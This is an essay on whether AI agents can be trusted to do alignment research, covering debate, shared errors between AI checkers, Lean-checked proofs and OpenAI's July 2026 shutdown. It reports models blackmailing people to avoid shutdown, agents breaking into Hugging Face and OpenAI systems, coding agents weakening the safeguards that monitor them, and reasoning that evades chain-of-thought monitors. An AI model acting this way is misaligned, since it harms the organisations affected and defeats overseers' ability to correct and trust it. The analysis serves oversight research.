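Leike has argued for years that checking work is easier than producing it, and in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he applied this to academic research, including alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved*, he added evidence from Anthropic's models. The company's automated audits, which work like Petri, showed large improvements over six months of 2025. The fixes were often simple. For example, some models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down, and a modest amount of new training data reduced this type of misbehaviour to almost zero.

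Leike's goal is still a model that only matches human experts at alignment research, though he adds that those experts should trust it more than themselves to do the work well. They could follow what it does because alignment research is their field.

The reader who warned Leike about copies of one model was apparently Jacob Pfau, who later co-wrote the paper with Bowkis. Leike agreed that correlated errors were a concern. He expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they could notice the errors and prompt the agents to avoid them. He also thought most of the small judgement calls in research don't matter much.

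This is a good answer for errors that people can recognise once they see them, but it doesn't cover errors that reviewers share with the agents, which are the ones that concern Bowkis and colleagues. Leike's suggestion that agents replicate the most interesting results many times has the same weakness. Replication exposes bugs and lucky results, but if every copy makes the same false assumption, adding copies is like going from ten tests to a hundred in the example above.

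Leike makes a stronger argument when he points to different kinds of evidence. Replying to another reader, he wrote that he would be sceptical if Anthropic had only automated audits. The company also has fixed tests, tools for looking inside models, investigations by its researchers and reports from millions of users. A flaw in the auditing model would not affect most of these. But all this evidence is about models whose work people can still understand, which Leike calls doing alignment "on easy mode", and he writes that the methods will have to change once people can't follow what a model is doing.

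### Training agents on easier tasks

If people can't reliably grade the hardest judgements, a developer could train agents on related tasks that people can grade and hope the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues call this generalisation. Suppose the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. A developer could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those results are known. The agent might learn a lot about what makes models behave honestly. But if the existing tests measure something other than honesty, the agent will become very good at predicting that instead.

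Checking whether the training worked is also hard, because it requires grading the hard task. Carlsmith suggests working up in steps. If people can grade physics problems of levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train a model on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result to estimate how it would do on level 3.

The estimate is reliable only if the step from level 2 to level 3 resembles the one before it. Irving distrusts this assumption, partly because of his experience with Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind was building in about 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without being racist. When they then trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but wrote viciously racist poems. Irving's interviewer pointed out that today's models are far more capable and probably generalise better. Irving accepted that this might be true, but said developers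 were relying on it too heavily. One of the two ideas in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment did not generalise even from chat replies to code.

### Using AI to help people judge

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people supervise work they couldn't judge by themselves. The best-known method is debate, which Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. When one debater finds a weak step in the other's argument, the debate narrows to that step, so the judge can rule on one small point without understanding the whole argument.

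Debate helps people in some experiments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41 percent of the time before a debate and 58 percent afterwards. That improvement is encouraging, but a reviewer who is wrong 42 percent of the time isn't reliable enough to approve a safety assessment. Results for AI judges were mixed: in one version of the experiment, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, although that fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of four oversight games, in which debate did best but all four worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

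Irving describes a more basic flaw, which Beth Barnes found in experiments at OpenAI. Human debaters argued over physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes changed the rules to stop several ways a dishonest debater could win, but she could not stop what researchers now call obfuscated arguments, in which the dishonest debater gave a long, complicated argument that contained a mistake, but neither debater knew where. The honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one replied that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Irving says that researchers still have no good solution, and that other forms of scalable oversight could have the same problem.

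A debate can also mislead without ending in the wrong verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters who make only accurate statements can still influence a judge through framing and choice of evidence. In a safety assessment, this matters because reviewers must judge how strong the evidence is as well as whether each statement is true.

Bowkis and colleagues also point out that dividing a hard judgement into parts can leave parts that are still hard. For example, someone has to decide how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model can teach us about a large new one, and experts may disagree. Dividing the work helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and nobody yet knows how often that is true in alignment research.

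The other gap is in combining the parts. Debate was designed for arguments whose conclusion follows if every step is correct, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on each other. In the example with ten tests, ten separate debates could correctly establish that each test was sound, and a developer who then treated the tests as independent would still underestimate the risk by a factor of a hundred. Scalable oversight is therefore more promising for finding errors in single papers than for producing the final estimate.

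### What reviewers would need

Any of these methods needs testing on questions whose answers the organisers know but the participants don't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of such questions. One is work that an expert can judge easily but a non-expert can't, so the expert's verdict shows whether AI help made the non-expert more accurate. The other is research that scientists finished after the agents' training data cutoff. Carlsmith similarly suggests having physicists from other specialties use AI to try to reproduce recent results in string theory.

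Such tests are biased because they use only questions that somebody has managed to settle, so they leave out the ones nobody can settle, which matter most here. Each new model has also usually learned about more of the finished research, which leaves fewer questions to test it on. Developers can partly avoid this by testing older models, but those are weaker than the agents they plan to use.

The same tests could show how to organise a review team. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving non-experts and agents a research problem with a known solution, then varying the team's structure and review method to see which versions reach the right answer. An organisation needs this information about its own staff. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets out a method for checking a model's claims. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person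 carries out the check incorrectly, and each organisation has to supply both rates.

Using an AI checker from a different company is an obvious way to reduce shared errors, but it seems to achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models on factual claims. If two checkers wrongly accept fractions $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the fraction of false claims that both accept is

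$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two checkers each accept 20 percent of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family, using one method of reading the models' internal signals. At that correlation, both checkers accept 9.8 percent of false claims. At the 0.26 they found across families, both accept 8.2 percent. If the developer keeps the same-family pair and halves each checker's error rate without changing the correlation, both accept only 4.2 percent. In the actual data, mixing families reduced the share that both accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with this method, but raised it from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another.

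Stronger models could therefore help reviewers considerably by being more accurate, at least on plain factual claims. But a safety assessment should not count a model from another company as a separate assumption. A different research method is more plausibly a separate assumption. Irving and Pfau have since left the institute to help found Resolution, a non-profit that plans to combine mathematical theory with experiments, so that a false result has to get past two different kinds of check. Its founders write that they are "not confident that automation will work in time", even if the agents are not scheming.

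Bowkis and colleagues also propose a direct test of review: one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. If the reviewers found 30 of 40 hidden errors, the developer could use the measured miss rate of 25 percent in its safety assessment. That rate might still understate how often reviewers miss errors in ordinary work, because the errors an agent hides on request may differ from those it makes by accident.

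## Theoretical computer science: proofs checked by machine, papers judged by people

Reviewers of alignment research can't be sure how many errors they miss. Theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do efficiently, has a much better way to catch errors, because a program can check a proof step by step. In 2026 AI systems began to produce proofs in large numbers, and theorists had to decide which ones deserved their attention.

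### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps, the definitions and a few axioms. It rejects any proof with a wrong or missing step, so an AI system's skill at persuasive writing doesn't help it get a proof accepted.

A proof that passes establishes the theorem as written in Lean, but someone still has to check that this is the intended theorem. Lean would accept a proof that every whole number that is both even and odd is greater than a million, since no such number exists. AI-written code can contain a similar flaw that is easy to miss, such as an assumption that never holds or a slightly altered definition. A person has to read the statement and its definitions to find it, which is usually far less work than reading the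 proof.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, advises readers to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which about 45 percent had some Lean code. A sign error led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. But in many cases, including this release, nobody had yet tested the Lean code systematically. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept a false proof. Even so, a Lean check is much stricter than ordinary peer review, in which a tired referee can miss a sign error.

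### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant had made in 1979. It concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers, or matrix. If the rows are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For an *n* × *n* matrix *A* with entries $a_{i,j}$,

$$\det(A) = \sum_{\sigma} \text{sgn}(\sigma) \prod_{i=1}^{n} a_{i,\sigma(i)} \qquad \text{perm}(A) = \sum_{\sigma} \prod_{i=1}^{n} a_{i,\sigma(i)}$$

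Here σ runs over every way to pick one entry from each row and column, and sgn(σ) is +1 or −1. A 20 × 20 matrix has about 2.4 quintillion such products. The signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that needs only a few thousand steps, but nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that a computer can evaluate with a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. The AI systems proved that the permanent is not in VP, so the two classes differ. In Anthropic's proof, the number of steps for large *n* is at least

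$$2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}} = n^{c(\log n)^{1/3}}$$

for some positive constant *c*, with logarithms to base 2. The exponent on the right keeps growing with *n*, so it eventually exceeds any fixed power. OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and 73,000 lines of Lean, and lists Claude as its only author, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). OpenAI's has about 440,000 lines of Lean. No mathematician had gone through either proof in full when the companies released them, but Lean checks that each step is valid, so nobody needs to read hundreds of thousands of lines to confirm it.

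### What a correct theorem is worth

In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result the most important of the year so far in his field. That was a human judgement, since Lean accepts any valid proof, however trivial the theorem. Much of the result's importance comes from its relation to the bigger question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, known as P versus NP. Valiant had suggested that an algebraic version, VP versus VNP, might be easier to settle.

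The algebraic version was easier, but settling it does not settle the original problem. Fortnow explains that circuits built from addition and multiplication may be much weaker than the ordinary logic circuits in computers. For example, a computer can try random numbers to quickly test whether an algebraic circuit always gives zero, but nobody knows an efficient way to do the corresponding test for logic circuits.

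Fortnow concluded that P versus NP was still "far out of reach for man or machine". Aaronson, also a complexity theorist, raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95 to 96 percent and did not rule out a proof within days. Neither doubted the new theorem, but they disagreed about what it might lead to, and a safety assessment also depends on judgements of this kind.

A checked proof can also leave people without much understanding. OpenAI's October release included a Lean-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson's blog *Shtetl-Optimized* quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help.

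Human proofs can cause the same difficulty. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours in 1985 checking every step of a colleague's proof, then being unable to tell his adviser the idea behind it. He knew the theorem was true but had little to build on. Researchers who can't explain why a result holds will struggle to choose the next question.

### Too many papers for the committee

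The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, changed its rules for 2027. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its 99-member programme committee explains that AI tools had made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. The committee expected more submissions, including more mediocre ones, and talks by authors who could not answer basic questions about their own papers.

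| Rule | The committee's reason | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| At most five papers per author | Leaves time for proper discussion of each paper | Students may lose out if their adviser submits many papers |
| Named authors | Authors should stand behind their work | Reviewers may favour well-known names |
| Public submissions | Discourages unfinished drafts and lets reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality | Authors may hold back early results |
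| A 20- to 30-minute video by an author | Tests whether an author understands the paper | Reviewers may mark down people who are less fluent in English |

In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), Fortnow, who welcomed the return of named authors, raised the concerns about students, early results and language. The STOC call for papers also requires every listed author to be human, so Anthropic could not have submitted its VP ≠ VNP paper with Claude as the author.

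STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. For 2027, the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 with new rules and many more without them, and the public list showed 1,665. Some may have dropped out since, because STOC treats a paper as withdrawn if its authors miss the video deadline. If three committee members read each of the 1,665 papers, each member would read about 50, compared with 24 for 800 papers.

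The five-paper limit restrains only the most prolific authors, so it doesn't affect a thousand newcomers who submit one paper each. Every paper also needs a video, which takes authors time because one of them has to appear on screen and AI may not give the talk. The video is supplementary material, and the committee describes the paper as the main thing it evaluates, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

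A video can reveal that an author doesn't understand a theorem, but it can't show whether the theorem is interesting, so reviewers still have to decide which papers to accept. Under the rules, they may use AI to check correctness and search earlier work, which should save a lot of time, but they must make that judgement themselves. In *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), Fortnow had predicted that referees would spend less time checking proofs and more time deciding whether the results merited publication. However, none of the committee's policy changes requires a Lean proof, so much of the checking remains.

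### Hiring on three papers

Conferences can limit what they accept for review, but universities influence how much researchers want to publish. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) repeats the saying "Deans can't read but they can count." If departments reward long publication lists and AI makes papers easier to produce, applicants have good reason to write more of them.

A group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. They also want departments to test candidates' understanding of those works more thoroughly, for instance in a blackboard talk. Under this rule a fourth recent paper would add nothing to an application, so candidates might do better to improve the first three.

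Huiberts's *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* describes similar limits in Europe, where many hiring committees ask for three papers and the German and Dutch research funders consider only a few publications per applicant. The limit works best if most employers adopt it, because applicants who expect some departments to keep counting papers will still want long publication lists.

Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October went further. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they recommend giving credit for new questions, clear explanations and work on shared resources, and placing less value on being the first to prove a result. They add that authors remain responsible for their claims even when a machine has checked them. Reingold's *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning* (2026) warns senior researchers against hoping that a few changes to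 publication rules will let their work stay much the same. STOC's committee has called its own rules experiments and will not announce its decisions on papers until February 2027.

### The question that comes before the proof

Mathematicians use "formalisation" to mean translating a theorem and its proof into a language such as Lean. AI has become very good at this. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that Claude produced a 13-million-line Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Africa, who calls formalisation the main bottleneck in alignment research, uses the word differently, to mean turning a vague worry into a precise question and judging whether the question captures the worry.

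For example, a researcher studying the idea that a chatbot's behaviour comes from a learned persona could define a persona as a cluster of similar internal states, a single hidden variable, or a pattern to which the model keeps returning. Each definition leads to different experiments, and an agent could run any of them competently. But if the definition misses what made personas worrying, the agent will answer the wrong question. According to Africa, three of the five research agendas under consideration had explicitly not found the right precise questions.

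Africa therefore advises funders to stop funding routine experiments and instead fund formalisation and open-ended technical work, such as finding a new proof strategy. Funding the right mathematicians would become much more valuable, because AI would make them more productive while their choice of abstractions remained hard to check. Africa also recommends testing new models on formalisation and on how well they choose research directions, since a sudden improvement would change the advice. A funder that followed this advice would rely heavily on its own ability to recognise good judgement, and Africa has low confidence in the recommendation to hire many people for their research taste.

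The theory results of autumn 2026 are evidence against part of this argument. Eight months after Africa forecast that theory would lag behind experiments, AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP without Geometric Complexity Theory, which human theorists had developed for this type of question. Choosing a different approach takes some form of research judgement. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture also introduced a new mathematical code that Moshkovitz found bizarre, so AI can invent useful concepts as well as work with existing ones. In another case Aaronson describes, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song credited AI with all the main ideas in their solution to a decades-old problem about networks.

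Models have also made progress on judgement inside AI companies. Claude, for example, passed the Anthropic alignment team's brainstorming interview. Africa admits that there is little numerical evidence on formalisation, and thinks models might be able to acquire research taste through reasoning and search. The prediction that AI would not take over formalisation within 18 months runs until September 2027, which now looks like a long time for it to hold.

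But in each of these mathematical cases, people had already posed the question, and a proof either worked or didn't. An AI system can try a hundred strange concepts and keep the one that leads to a proof, but it gets no such signal when it proposes a definition of deceptive alignment. The results undermine the claim that models will be slow to develop research judgement in general, but they are much weaker evidence about how quickly models will learn to judge whether a formal question captures an informal worry.

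### Where the comparison fails

VP versus VNP is a stand-in for a harder question, P versus NP. Both have exact statements, so theorists can describe precisely how the stand-in falls short. Alignment researchers usually have an exact description only of the stand-in. They can fully specify an honesty test, but "this model will not covertly pursue its own aims" has no formal statement, so no proof can establish how much the test leaves out.

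Carlsmith counts formal methods among the ways to make alignment research checkable, and they can still help with parts of the problem. For example, Lean could check a theorem that the honest side wins a debate whenever it can point to the flaw in its opponent's argument. The theorem would be correct, but it would not apply to the human debates at OpenAI in which neither side could find the flaw. Lean can't test whether honest debaters can point to the flaw in practice, so someone would have to run that test.

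The burden on reviewers would also be heavier in alignment. Suppose a reviewer needs ten hours to check a theory paper and four more to decide whether it is worth publishing. Reviewing 800 papers would then take 11,200 hours, and reviewing 1,665 would take 23,310. If Lean checked every proof, reviewing all 1,665 would take only 6,660 hours, less than reviewing 800 without Lean. Most alignment papers would still need the full 14 hours, unless AI reviewers became trustworthy enough to do some of the checking.

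Mistakes in judging theorems also do little harm. If STOC accepts a dull theorem, the audience loses half an hour, and if it rejects an important one, the authors can submit it elsewhere. Theorists can wait years for somebody to understand a proof, but a developer with a new model to release can't, and its misjudgements could be dangerous. A rule like STOC's, under which a named person must be able to explain each result, would therefore be more valuable in a safety assessment than at a conference. It would also be harder to follow, because the developer would have to leave out favourable results that nobody on its staff understood.

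## OpenAI's research agents and the halt of July 2026

A rule that a named person must be able to explain every result would be especially hard to follow at OpenAI, where AI agents now work many more hours than people. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI totalled the running time of its researchers' coding agents in eight-hour workdays. Before June, the agents' total was below that of the human staff. By mid-August, it was 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

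OpenAI also reported that it now had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and expects such a system could also do alignment research. But the company had shut down part of its training system in July because of a security incident involving its agents.

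### Research with several agents at once

OpenAI's researchers use agents throughout the day, often several at a time. Some teams have held office hours to help colleagues fix broken experiments. Fewer people now attend, apparently because agents are good at fixing these problems, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI's supply of chips had also grown.

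On 18 November OpenAI published a second report titled *Research acceleration*. Agents now ran for an average of 5.7 agent workdays a day per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, up from just over $600 in mid-August. Part of the increase may come from a shift to more expensive models. A researcher costs $1,200 a day at $150 an hour, the rate in Anthropic's ten-failures experiment, so the median researcher's agents would cost an outside customer twice as much as the researcher.

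Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the agents produce more than three days of "research output" for every day that people work. But OpenAI measured only how long the agents ran, so an agent that spends six hours on a fix that doesn't work adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem in the same time.

To find out what the agents were doing, OpenAI sorted the text they produced by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Writing code was the largest category in January and has grown since, as have technical help and watching training runs. High-level planning is still a minimal share of the text. That share would probably be small even if agents did all the planning, because a decision takes a paragraph and the code to carry it out may take thousands of lines. OpenAI also reports that people still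 set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and choose whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, which is better evidence of who makes the decisions.

### How often agents need help

In November OpenAI estimated how often agents finish a task without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimates for tasks of two lengths.

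| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

How much this helps depends on how people use the agents. Suppose a project consists of four tasks of two to four hours, and each succeeds or fails independently. The chance that agents complete all four unaided rose from 0.3 percent to 4.5 percent, a sixteenfold increase. But if a person repairs each failure so the project can continue, the average number of repairs per project fell only from 3.1 to 2.2. Researchers who give agents more than about 1.4 times as many tasks as before will therefore have more failures to repair, and their use of agents has grown by much more than that.

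OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so some of the improvement could come from better delegation. For the September success rates, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Fuzzy tasks are the most likely to have uncertain outcomes, so the rates are a poor guide to them. People had also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

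Success also varied by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models.

Researchers nevertheless value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its compute, to keep the best agents. The headcount figure implies that the agents make a team about 1.7 times as productive, compared with 1.3 times at most in Leike's informal poll a year earlier. The comparison is rough because both polls were hypothetical and had different respondents.

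OpenAI's interviewees still complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in early September, they credited people. But they said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for pre-training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. That is some evidence that agents have started to contribute ideas as well as labour.

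### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which uses data up to spring 2026, presents a similar division of labour, in which agents are very strong once someone has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up a small training program without breaking it. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

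Claude also succeeded at 76 percent of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged the results. A task is open-ended if the engineer doesn't know in advance what the answer will look like. In one case a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the responsible setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken two to three days. The task was difficult but not fuzzy, because once Claude changed the setting the jobs either ran or crashed.

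Anthropic came closer to measuring research judgement by using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A judging model that could see how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had picked moments when the human choice could have been better, so the result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. But the improvement from one model to the next supports the view that research taste gets better as models do.

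Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development by August, up from under 1 percent in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervise. Claude could therefore lead a quarter of the work without choosing any of the questions. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* provides an outside check, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

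Anthropic expects that human code review could become a bottleneck, and it already has an automated reviewer read every proposed change. It estimates that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. That is useful, since the bugs had got past some very good engineers, but a company that relied on the reviewer alone would have missed the other two thirds.

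### Two research questions without an answer key

In August 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on research that has no ready-made score (*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, 2026). They asked researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power to answer the questions and write their own papers. The researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

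The agents gave up on promising ideas too early. The reviewers found some of the proposed directions impressive, but the agents dropped them after quick tests on poor or synthetic data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. Both runs ended with hours left and more than half of the budget for model use unspent. The agents had used AI tools to review their drafts, and these reviews contained many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings.

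A laboratory might be able to fix some of this without a better model. The software that runs the agents could reject a draft until it included a new experiment for each serious criticism. One reader pointed out that the trial tested the models together with OpenClaw, the software that organised their work, and that better software might have made more of the time and budget. Instructions alone would probably not be enough, because the agents had ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how often to get reviews.

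Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for their position in the debate on self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study. OpenAI has released stronger models since the trial. The trial is still better evidence about fuzzy research than the companies' success rates, because experts judged the finished work and the researchers spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs.

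### Alignment work in the same totals

None of these figures separates alignment research from capability research. The 3.1 agent-workdays, the success rates and Claude's 26 percent could all be the same whether agents spent 5 percent of their time on alignment or 50 percent.

OpenAI does divide its researchers' own contributions by field. Contributions to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, grew by 77 percent between January and September, the largest absolute increase in any field. OpenAI connects the growth to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of the July incident. The growth is encouraging, but the figure counts only human effort. When agents run for several days for each day a person works, a field can gain people and still fall behind if other fields get more of the agents and chips.

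The two kinds of research can also be hard to tell apart. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that progress on alignment has been closely intertwined with general progress. Training on human feedback, for instance, made models follow their users' wishes and was also key to building the first AI assistants. Pachocki says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but prioritizes self-improving AI and automated alignment research. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary of the same title, observes that these two aims look like nearly the same line of development. Leike warned of this overlap in 2022, and it makes how a company divides its agents' time more important.

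### What stopped in July

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents also compromised OpenAI's own research systems.

On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. A container is a closed-off workspace where a program can run without affecting the rest of the system. Reinforcement learning often depends on containers, because a model can learn to program by writing code, running it and receiving a reward if it works. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet.

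OpenAI fairly quickly restored a more restricted way to run code, then examined each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, while its staff strengthened the research environments and attacked them to look for weaknesses. On 18 August, four weeks after the shutdown, the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A significant number of workloads involving Astra, OpenAI's next class of models, were also waiting to move to more secure environments.

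Much other research continued, and experiments per active experimenter reached a record high in August. But where the halt applied, more capable agents could not have worked around it except by breaking out again. People can still read, argue and plan when their laboratory closes, whereas agents can't do anything without somewhere to run. A laboratory that has handed its work to agents therefore loses more when the place they run turns out to be unsafe.

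The halt also affected alignment research, which often uses the same clusters and models. OpenAI sensibly chose to move safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first, but it was still building those environments when it needed them. The new standards require stronger isolation for any model-written code, and enough separate barriers that one compromised workload can't reach the internet by itself. If the environments had existed in June, alignment researchers could have continued with much less delay.

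OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon and is investing in using them to attack its own barriers continuously. Stronger models could help a great deal, since people can't test every barrier every day, but these models also create a new risk. EconoTimes reports that, according to an October incident report from OpenAI, two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Agents that maintain a laboratory's defences therefore must not have permission to change the parts that monitor them.

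### Who could stop the agents

Before that summer, OpenAI had never paused any part of AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In July it was reacting to harm that had already happened, but in August it acted earlier. On 7 August it had preliminary evidence that Astra might have "Critical" cyber capabilities, the level at which its Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development until it had better safeguards. OpenAI restricted Astra, although Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

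The August decision is good evidence that a company's written rules can limit its research. However, OpenAI both wrote the rule and judged whether the model had reached the threshold. It told the US government about the delay voluntarily, according to a White House official in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company also had a commercial reason not to wait long. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, so OpenAI's delay gave a competitor time it could use.

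OpenAI also set out when staff should stop a run. For the most serious alerts, its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default when the evidence is unclear.

Staff also need a quick way to find and stop the right run. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a tool for this called Control Room, which the company announced on 9 November, almost four months after it shut down the container service.

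### Monitoring as a limit

Authority to stop a run is useful only if someone notices that the run needs stopping. OpenAI's new monitoring system starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it generates each small piece of text. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the agent's actions and reasoning. Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored the runs it considered riskiest, rather than every run that used tools.

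The new system adds roughly 20 percent to the compute needed to run the models it monitors. If the supply of chips is fixed, monitoring uses about 17 percent of it and the agents' work gets the rest. Monitoring makes research safer but isn't research, so it shouldn't count towards a promise of compute for alignment research.

Pachocki argues that being able to check alignment methods may now matter more than the methods themselves. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to a new situation, so researchers have to watch what it does. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, respected a boundary against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training.

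OpenAI's main method has been to monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while it works. The company rewards the model for its results but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning. Training then gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan, and a monitor that reads the reasoning may detect such a plan. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, partly so that it would never come under pressure to make the reasoning look better.

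This method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Pachocki expects general AI progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring".

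A stronger agent can do more research, but its developer may therefore have less reason to trust it to work unattended, and automated research depends on that trust. Pachocki thinks the problem may be solvable, and hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that read a model's internal activity. More capable models might also make better monitors, though they would have to improve faster than the models they watch.

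Pachocki wants automated research to produce better methods of alignment and monitoring, and argues that the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI. Kahn calls this argument circular. A developer could avoid the circularity if agents that people can still monitor found better methods before the developer trained agents that people can't monitor. Finding those methods would take time, which is a reason to slow down, and Pachocki does call for voluntary slowdowns. Pachocki thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

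### Where the compute went

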